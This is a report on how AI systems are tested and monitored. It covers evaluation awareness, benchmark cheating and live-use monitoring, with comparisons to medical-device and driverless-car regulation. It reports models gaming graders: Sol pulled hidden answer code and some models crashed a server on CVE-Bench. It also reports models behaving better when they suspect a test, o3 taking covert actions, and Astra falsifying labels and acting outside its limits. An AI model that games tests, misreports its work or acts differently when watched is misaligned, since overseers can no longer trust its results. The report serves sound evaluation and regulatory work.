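Suppose the agent recognises 90% of the test requests. It misdirects 1 payment in 10,000 when it recognises the test and 3 in 1,000 when it doesn't. Its overall error rate in testing is then 0.39 in 1,000. A test of 100,000 requests would find about 39 wrong payments, and the provider could claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 with far more than 95% confidence. If the agent rarely mistakes customers' requests for tests, the rate in use would be close to 3 in 1,000, or 60 wrong payments a month. Running more of the same tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.39 in 1,000.

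Repeating a test doesn't expose gaming either. An agent that passes by editing the status field will pass every time, and each pass will look legitimate.

### How often models mention a test

Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Heidari and colleagues describe a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In that study, such mentions became more common with reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), and the increase was large even when the training targeted only capabilities. Developers may therefore be increasing evaluation awareness without trying to.

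OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing and safeguards document released with the model, includes Apollo's latest figures. At "xhigh" reasoning effort, Astra mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At "max", Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo tested for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. In one, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended).

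Models mention being in a test less often when the tasks come from ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with simulated tools and found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its runs and Sol in 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but a mix of models produced those sessions, so the simulation may not explain the whole gap. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model showed awareness in its reasoning, Astra still received about 57% fewer. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's advantage on these tasks, though unexpressed awareness still could.

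Regulators should be careful about comparing such percentages between reports, because they depend heavily on the grader's instructions. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for signs of awareness in responses from Olmo 3, an open model. On a four-point scale, with an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt, GPT-5.4 gave a score above zero to about 3% to 6% of the responses from the fully or partly fine-tuned versions. The share rose to 57% to 67% on a scale from 0 to 100.

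### What a model leaves out

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats written mentions of a test as a lower bound on how often models notice one, because models may notice without writing it down and testers can often read only part of the reasoning.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs in 6.5% of cases that the model was aware of being tested but did not write this down. The model expressed such awareness in writing in only 0.8% of cases, so a tester who relied on its written reasoning would have missed most instances.

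Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Astra also wrote very short or empty reasoning more often than Sol. These results don't show that Astra hides its awareness of being tested when nobody asks it to. But when its reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed one than it would be for GPT-5.5.

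*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards whether it recognised a test doesn't reveal whether it did so during the original task. The question may itself suggest a test. Researchers can instead train a model to leave a visible sign whenever it takes something for a test. One such model adds type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, only in evaluations. They can then look for cases where the model adds the hints but never mentions a test. Such cases show that awareness of a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't write about it, but they can't show how common this is in a product without the special training.

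A model may behave differently when tested without recognising a particular test. In another study that Heidari and colleagues cite, researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models scored as safer on safety benchmarks afterwards, without mentioning any test. Ordinary training data probably contains a lot of writing about AI tests, so this could happen unintentionally.

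### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman, writing for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defined evaluation cheating, which covers test gaming, as solving a task "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement" by exploiting a mismatch between what the evaluators meant to measure and the test they built. A model can cheat in this sense without breaking an explicit rule. NIST explains that, for measurement, the evaluator's intent matters rather than the model's.

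CAISI searched its past test records and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets the answer from elsewhere, such as an online walkthrough. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automated scoring without doing the intended task. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known security flaws, some models simply crashed the server. Cheating produced the successful solution in at least 4.8% of the records for that benchmark, compared with 0.3% for Cybench, another security benchmark, and 0.1% to 0.2% for each kind of cheating on SWE-bench Verified.

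Those shares are small, but on a test with few hard tasks, cheating can decide the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

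| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, because the result depends heavily on how testers detect and treat cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest and lies far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 11.3-hour figure follows the usual rule, but it depends on METR having caught the cheating, and it counts a task as failed even if Sol could have solved it honestly.

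Counting unintended solutions as failures can greatly understate a system's ability. When Anthropic rechecked the results of a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, it found 11 problems with unintended solutions that its first check had missed. It blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, and the system still got eight of them right. For METR's long tasks, a rerun without the loopholes would similarly be better evidence than any choice of scoring rule.

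METR still concluded that Sol was not far more capable than other leading models, but it based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. A regulator who receives a single time horizon should ask for the results under all three rules, along with the number of cheating attempts. METR believes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the record should also include the instructions.

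### Does noticing a test change behaviour?

Evaluation awareness may be less worrying than it sounds, because a model can notice a test and still behave the same way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that awareness and reasoning about grading appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects", though Anthropic considered both trends worth watching. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests. On this view, even Apollo's figure of 50.6% might matter little.

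To find out whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only whether the model treats it as a test. They can't find this out by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because a strange scenario may make the model both more suspicious and more cautious, even if the suspicion doesn't cause the caution.

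Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 partway through a task to see whether awareness of being tested changed its behavior. They measured covert actions, in which a model hides or misreports something relevant to its work. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Changes in both directions are fairly strong evidence that awareness made o3 behave better in these tests. The size of the effect is less certain, because o3 may still recognize a test after that reasoning is removed, and the edits may affect its behavior in other ways.

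Other models gave different results. Heidari and colleagues cite one study that also altered the written reasoning and found only a limited effect in open models, and another in which awareness of being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. A provider that cites the "modest" effect in one model therefore hasn't shown that the effect is also modest in another.

Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if they see no real consequences. The kind of test a model suspects also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning treated requests as a test of following instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits. An average effect near zero could therefore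 hide large effects in opposite directions.

UK AISI tested Astra in simulated, difficult cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked external software projects, and its reasoning often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test would exaggerate the danger in real use. But in earlier real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits. UK AISI was still running experiments to distinguish between these possibilities when OpenAI published Astra's system card.

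### What each remedy can establish

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| More realistic tasks | How the system behaves when fewer clues point to a test | That the model noticed nothing |
| Reading transcripts | That a model gamed a task or mentioned a test | That a model which mentioned nothing was unaware |
| Access to the model's internals | Whether changing a signal linked to tests changes behaviour | That the signal represents awareness and nothing else |
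| Comparison with live use | Whether the test predicted the failure rate | Why the rates differ |

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Replacing a placeholder email address won't reduce that awareness much if no customer would ever make the request. In OpenAI's replayed coding sessions, a judge model asked to pick the real session chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra still showed awareness in nearly a tenth of its runs.

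A realistic task can still have a loophole, so Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly. In UK AISI's tests, Astra acted outside its limits in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The lower figure is useful to a company that will give the same instruction, but it would mislead one that won't.

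Transcripts are better evidence of gaming than of awareness, because gaming usually involves actions that a reader can check. But testers have to read a lot of them. If a model cheats in 0.3% of runs, a tester who reads 100 transcripts at random has a 74% chance of seeing no cheating. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to search the full set. Someone should still check a sample of the transcripts these tools passed as well as those they flagged.

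Transcripts that show no misbehaviour are also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

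Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a simple statistical test that looks for a pattern in the model's activity. Heidari and colleagues did this for six open models. At the best layer of each model, the probe had a better than 70% chance of ranking a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 50%. But the probe's scores had almost no relation to whether the model's responses mentioned a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes mostly respond to the structured format of benchmark questions, which may explain the weak relation. A probe might therefore label a real customer's complaint as a test because it is written as a numbered list.

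Changing a model's internal signals and observing the effect is more informative than only reading them. When Anthropic suppressed signals linked to awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and little effect elsewhere. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic acknowledges that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its tests suggest. It also offers the harmless explanation that suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would protect real users as well. Few outside evaluators can run this experiment because developers rarely grant the necessary access. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should get the same access as the developer's own testers.

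Of these remedies, only comparison with live use measures the gap between test and live results, which is what a regulator cares about. The refund company could compare the agent's wrong-payment rate in the test with its rate on live requests of the same kinds. A higher live rate would show that the test had underestimated the rate, though the cause could be a slow database rather than the agent recognizing the test. Equal rates would be good evidence that neither awareness of the test nor gaming had distorted the result much, if the company checks live payments as carefully as test ones. It would have to trace where the live payments went, because an agent that games the status field in the test may do the same with real orders.

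## Evidence from live use in medicine, road vehicles and AI services

The refund company needs a live failure rate to compare with its test results, but it can't count misdirected payments that nobody reports. Makers of medical devices and automated vehicles have dealt with similar gaps for years, and regulators of AI services can learn from their methods and mistakes.

### From events to a rate

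The company has to decide what counts as a failure before it starts counting. If staff notice a misdirected payment and recall the money within an hour, the company could reasonably count that as a failure or leave it out. But if it switches between the two, it can't compare one month with the next.

The definition of a crash can change the crash count several-fold. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, examined 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 in which automated driving was switched on. It estimated that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot.

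The company also has to count exposure, meaning the occasions when the event could have happened. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021, but it doesn't require companies to report the miles they drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and 50 for its former rival Cruise. Only Waymo shares its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't tell which company's cars crashed more often per mile. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), NHTSA set up the crash database mainly to spot defects and enforce recalls. A list of crashes may be enough for that, but comparing the safety of fleets also requires their mileage.

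Under-reporting lowers the count of events. If the refund company receives 12 complaints in a month with 20,000 requests, the apparent failure rate is 0.6 in 1,000. To find out how many wrong payments never lead to a complaint, staff could trace a random sample of payments. Say they find 10 wrong ones, and customers had complained about only four. The estimate for the month is then

$$\frac{\text{complaints}}{\text{share of wrong payments that lead to a complaint}} = \frac{12}{0.4} = 30$$

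or 1.5 in 1,000, which is above the provider's claimed limit. With only 10 cases, though, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so the 12 complaints could stand for as few as 16 wrong payments or as many as 98. Narrowing that range would take thousands more checks.

Human corrections also distort live failure rates. If staff stop wrong refunds before the money goes out, the measured rate will be lower than the agent's own error rate. The company should therefore record what the agent tried to do before anyone stepped in.

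In medicine, a correct warning can look false if doctors act on it and prevent the illness. Software might warn doctors about 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without intervention. If the doctors prevent half of those illnesses, the records will show 80 apparent false alarms instead of 60.

The company then needs a comparison, such as its own staff's error rate. This comparison is fair only if the staff and the AI system handle a similar mix of easy and hard requests.

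To detect a change, the company can set an alarm level in advance. If the agent normally misdirects 10 payments a month, an alarm set at 17 would go off by chance about once every three years. If the failure rate doubled, the alarm would have a 78% chance of going off in the first month. A company with a tenth of the requests would normally see one wrong payment a month. An alarm set at four would then have only a 14% chance per month of detecting a doubling, and would take about seven months on average. A provider that pools data from all its customers can detect a change much sooner than any one of them.

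Someone also has to decide in advance what to do when an alarm goes off. For example, the company could have staff handle every refund until it finds the cause, or go back to the previous version of the agent.

### Medical devices before and after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices through three main routes. For 510(k) clearance, the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires the strongest evidence, usually including clinical studies. Most AI devices go through 510(k), where tests on past scans or records are often enough.

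Clearance therefore doesn't necessarily show that patients do better. Tobey and colleagues quote a 2025 summit report from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on this point. They also note that in the study of AI device recalls, many came within a year of clearance.

A study of a sepsis prediction model showed how far performance in use can fall short. Epic Systems supplied the model, which predicts this life-threatening reaction to infection, with its widely used patient-record software. The model hadn't gone through FDA review, so hospitals had little evidence of its performance besides Epic's own figures. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

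Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model had a 63% chance of scoring a random stay with sepsis higher than a random stay without it. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert level that the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, so most were for patients whom doctors were already treating.

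Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In October 2022, the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. The 2021 figures come from one medical centre and an old version, so they are weak evidence of how the model hospitals use today performs. The study's design is still worth copying because it included every stay, not only those with an alert, which allowed the researchers to count the cases the model had missed.

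The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) acknowledges that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. A device's performance can drift when patients, clinical practice or hospital equipment changes. The FDA asked makers and hospitals how they measure performance in use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they divide the checking between experts and software. It took comments until 1 December 2025 and stressed that the document was neither policy nor draft guidance. Tobey and colleagues point out that the agency didn't ask for comments on its own processes. The questions indicate what the FDA is worried about, but not how much drift it would tolerate.

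The FDA has been more definite about updates. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a maker can use its original application to get permission for future changes. The plan has three parts: the changes the maker intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make each change in it without a new application.

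For software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans, the plan might include retraining the model on scans from new machines. It might also require each new version to find at least 92% of the strokes in a set of scans kept out of training. The plan would not cover retraining the software to look for tumours as well. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

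Such plans can let a device get worse in small steps. If each update may find half a percentage point fewer strokes than the version before, eight updates could all pass and leave the device four points worse than the one the FDA reviewed. A plan should also compare every version with the original. The maker needs some new scans for each test, because if it keeps adjusting the model to pass on the same scans, the model will gradually fit those scans better than it fits real patients.

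### UN rules for automated vehicles

In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Under the first, UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), national authorities approve a type of vehicle. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

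The manufacturer must submit a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes this as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, which make up for each other's weaknesses. A simulator can run a thousand versions of a child stepping out from behind a van, but testers have to check its braking distances on a track. Public roads add the odd things that real drivers do, which the other two leave out.

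UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, and that auditors examine how the manufacturer manages safety over the system's whole life. After release, the manufacturer must monitor and report on performance. Each vehicle carries a recorder so that an authority can find out what the system did before a crash.

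Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but authorities will still have to decide what evidence shows this. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) should help them decide. The forum plans to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. Until then, two authorities could reasonably ask for different evidence about the same vehicle.

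UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. The Regulation may take longer, since the UN's earlier rules on automated lane keeping took seven months. Each country also has to decide whether to adopt the Global Technical Regulation, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

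On 2 October, the European Commission proposed several amendments, including an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The plan makes sense because a faulty update can reach thousands of cars overnight. A provider that updates a refund agent for all its customers at once creates the same kind of risk.

### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US areas. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

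| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them or who was hurt. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only about three such crashes, compared with the about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Such a small count makes the rate uncertain, but even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, it would be about 85% below the human rate.

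The figures for human drivers come from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo limits them to passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

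IIHS checked the comparison independently for four cities over about 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. It found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's, although IIHS used different criteria for which crashes to include. Both analyses depend on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports, and results varied widely between cities. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, based on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin.

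Critics often say the comparison is too lenient because the human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. The UN's competent driver standard is presumably stricter. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its partial answer is an insurance study covering 25 million miles, which was still under peer review. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

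Some dangerous behaviour never appears in crash statistics. Shepardson reported for Reuters in February 2026 that federal investigators were examining a Waymo that struck a child near a school and others that drove past school buses while children were getting on or off. If a car passes a stopped bus and nobody is hurt, the table above doesn't change. Regulators therefore need to count some violations even when they cause no harm, just as the refund company should count each time its agent opens the wrong customer's account.

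Waymo's caution doesn't seem to have made rear-end collisions more common than they are for human drivers, though a cautious car could cause crashes by stopping where other drivers don't expect it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed crash reports and found that Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always excessive caution, such as stopping on a freeway. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. They are 48% less common than for human drivers, while crashes at intersections are 96% less common.

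The comparison leaves out freeways and snow, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result, although its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a test without any deaths. The evidence is strong that these cars injure fewer people on the streets where they now drive, but much weaker that they would do so in a winter service in Minneapolis.

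### Monitoring AI services

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as people use it. Some of the data may come from the companies that use the system. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the high-risk requirements, so the duty will matter mainly once those requirements apply, from December 2027 at the earliest.

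The provider of the hiring system will find this harder than a taxi company does, because a crash leaves a damaged car, but an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. If the provider counts only complaints or bad hires, it will miss nearly all the wrongful rejections. Although this would take employers some time, the provider could instead ask them to send a random 2% of rejected applications to experienced recruiters, who would review 200 out of 10,000 rejections. If they judged six of those applicants qualified, the provider would estimate that 3% of all rejections were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%.

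For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. They run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model itself | 5 days |
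| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Short deadlines help an authority warn others, but they don't help it find incidents that the provider hasn't noticed. A provider that barely monitors its model will learn of incidents late, so its deadlines will also start late. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by saying that providers need to keep track of relevant information beforehand, because it is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone recognises an incident. They also state that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

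Signatories to the Code have to review their safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Incidents with similar models also count. This helps with rare failures, because a provider can learn from a competitor's accident without waiting for its own. But as with NHTSA's crash reports, an authority can't tell from the number of incidents alone which model is more dangerous. If one provider reports four incidents and another reports one, the authority also needs to know how much people used each model.

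The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs an AI Live Testing scheme in which firms try out AI systems with real customers under controlled conditions, with support from the regulator and a specialist testing company. The first group, announced in December 2025, included the banks NatWest and Monzo. The regulator can see problems that never reach an incident report, such as customers who misunderstand an answer but don't complain. However, firms with the weakest systems have the least reason to volunteer, so the results are better evidence about how to test AI than about how safe it is across the industry.

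### When an update makes old evidence invalid

Live evidence builds up slowly, and an update can make it out of date in a day. Waymo's crash comparison pools all the software versions its cars have used, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes for each one. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but if a new version doubled the injury-crash rate for 5 million miles, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. Waymo says it judges each new version separately before release, through its safety case, and that the crash comparison isn't meant to show whether a version is safe enough.

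Old evidence stays valid after a change to the system if the change can't affect the result that the evidence supports. When the refund company corrects a spelling mistake in its fixed confirmation email, the payment record still counts. A new language model can affect the failure rate, so the live count has to start again from zero, as the test runs do. The Code similarly doesn't require new assessments to repeat the parts of earlier ones that are still appropriate.

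A rule that requires new tests only after a software change would miss changes in the system's users or surroundings. The monitoring plan should therefore also list changes such as a hospital buying new scanners or staff no longer reading refund requests before approving them.

Companies usually check an update in live use by releasing it gradually, but misdirected payments are too rare for a small release to show quickly whether their rate has doubled. The company will learn more by counting a frequent early sign, such as the agent opening the wrong account and then correcting itself. If this normally happens in 2% of requests, a new version that handles 2,000 requests in its first month should do it about 40 times, and 80 would be a clear warning. The company first needs older data showing that this sign and misdirected payments tend to rise together.

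### Systems with no fixed use

The FDA's change control plans depend on an intended use. The maker of the stroke software can promise that every version will find 92% of strokes because finding strokes is the device's only job. The summit report that Tobey and colleagues quote warns that generative and agentic tools seriously challenge this approach because they can do so many things. A provider can also avoid review by describing its product's purpose differently. According to Tobey and colleagues, the FDA hadn't approved any generative AI device for mental health by February 2026, and some companies probably avoid the process by saying their chatbots are for wellness.

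The provider of a general assistant could still write a change control plan for a few high-stakes uses if it declares and tests them separately. Before each update, it would test those uses against fixed limits and use ordinary quality checks for everything else.

The vehicle approach has a different problem, because conversations have no unit equivalent to a mile. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a month, of which 10,000 are about chest pain or similar emergencies. If 2% of those 10,000 contain dangerous advice, 200 people a month receive it. The provider could truthfully report an overall failure rate of 1 in 50,000 conversations. It should instead report the rate for each serious kind of use, with the number of conversations of that kind.

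There is no good human baseline either. Police and insurers have counted crashes for decades, but nobody has counted how often people get bad advice from friends or search engines. Providers also tend not to see the harm that an assistant's advice causes. For example, a person who stays at home with a heart attack on an assistant's advice doesn't report it to the provider. Providers could ask some users later what they did, or work with hospitals that already ask patients where they sought advice. Either method would give a rough figure at best, since many people won't answer.

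Other parts of the vehicle rules are easier to apply to AI assistants. An auditor can examine how a provider handles complaints and decides on updates, whatever the assistant is for. A log of an agent's tool calls serves much the same purpose as a car's data recorder, and an authority can require providers to report usage alongside incidents. These measures work best for agents that act through tools, because payments and file deletions leave records that advice doesn't.

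Providers also have to monitor what people use a system for. Tobey and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act treated general chatbots as an example of limited risk, and that therapy then turned out to be one of their main uses. If one in a hundred conversations in a provider's logs concerns mental health, the assistant in effect has a new use, and the provider should test it for that use before the next update.

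## How the evidence is assembled and judged

The refund provider could give a regulator thousands of test records, a code review and months of logs without showing that the agent pays the right people. To connect this evidence to a claim, the provider can write a safety case, as the UN rules require for automated vehicles. A good safety case also states the conditions under which its argument would fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

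*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to companies that build the most advanced models. These companies should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. As under Article 9 of the AI Act, somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

### A safety case for the refund agent

Suppose 80% of the refund company's customers log in before they ask for a refund and 20% write by email. The provider claims that the agent misdirects fewer than 1 payment per 1,000 requests. For customers who log in, the payment tool refuses to refund anyone else's order. If that rule works, only email requests can lead to misdirected payments, and the provider's claim holds as long as the agent misdirects fewer than 5 payments per 1,000 email requests.

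To support that looser limit with 95% confidence, the provider needs 598 clean runs on different email requests. Without the rule, it would need 2,995 to support the whole claim. The argument reduces the testing by four-fifths, but the claim now depends on the rule and on the share of customers who write by email. If that share rose to 40%, the limit for email requests would fall to 2.5 in 1,000 and the provider would need 1,197 clean runs.

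| Step in the argument | Evidence | Rating | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who log in can get refunds only for their own orders | A review of the payment tool's code; 500 attempts to refund someone else's order, all refused | Strong | A flaw in the login, or a way for staff to override the rule |
| At most 20% of requests come by email | A year of records | Strong | A change in how customers make contact |
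| The agent misdirects fewer than 5 in 1,000 email requests | 600 different simulated requests without a wrong payment | Weak, because the emails were written to human staff and a language model played the customers | A wrong payment in a further test |
| Graders notice wrong payments | Two people traced each rightful recipient separately and agreed | Strong | A complaint about a payment they had passed |
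| The agent treats real customers as it treats test customers | None | Missing | A higher failure rate in live use |
| The company runs the version that the provider tested | Dated version records | Strong | A new language model |

A regulator shouldn't average these ratings, because the conclusion depends on every step. The evidence is strong for customers who log in and weak for those who write by email. The provider could next run the agent silently alongside the staff for a month. It would receive about 4,000 real emails, which would supply much of the missing evidence.

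### When pass marks disagree

The provider's figure of 1 in 1,000 is a numerical limit on harm. A regulator could instead name outcomes that must never occur in testing, or compare the agent with the staff it replaces or its previous version.

Suppose a new version of the agent handles 20,000 test requests. It misdirects 12 payments and once tells a man his former partner's new address. The previous version misdirected 3 payments in a test of the same size, and staff normally misdirect 3 in 1,000.

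| Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never discloses one customer's address to another | One disclosure | Fail |
| Fewer wrong payments than staff | 12, against about 60 | Pass |
| No more wrong payments than the previous version | 12, against 3 | Fail |
| Fewer than 1 wrong payment in 1,000, with 95% confidence | 0.6 in 1,000, with an upper limit of 0.97 | Pass |

The rise from 3 to 12 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 3.5% of the time.

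A ban on certain outcomes suits failures that are unacceptable however well the system performs on average, but passing the test doesn't show that they will never happen. If the agent had disclosed no addresses in 20,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as three a month. A provider is also more likely to pass if it runs fewer tests, so the regulator has to set the number beforehand.

Comparing the agent with staff shows whether customers as a whole would be better off, but it can hide a change in which customers are harmed. Staff errors may be scattered across customers, while the agent's may fall mostly on relatives who share a surname and postcode.

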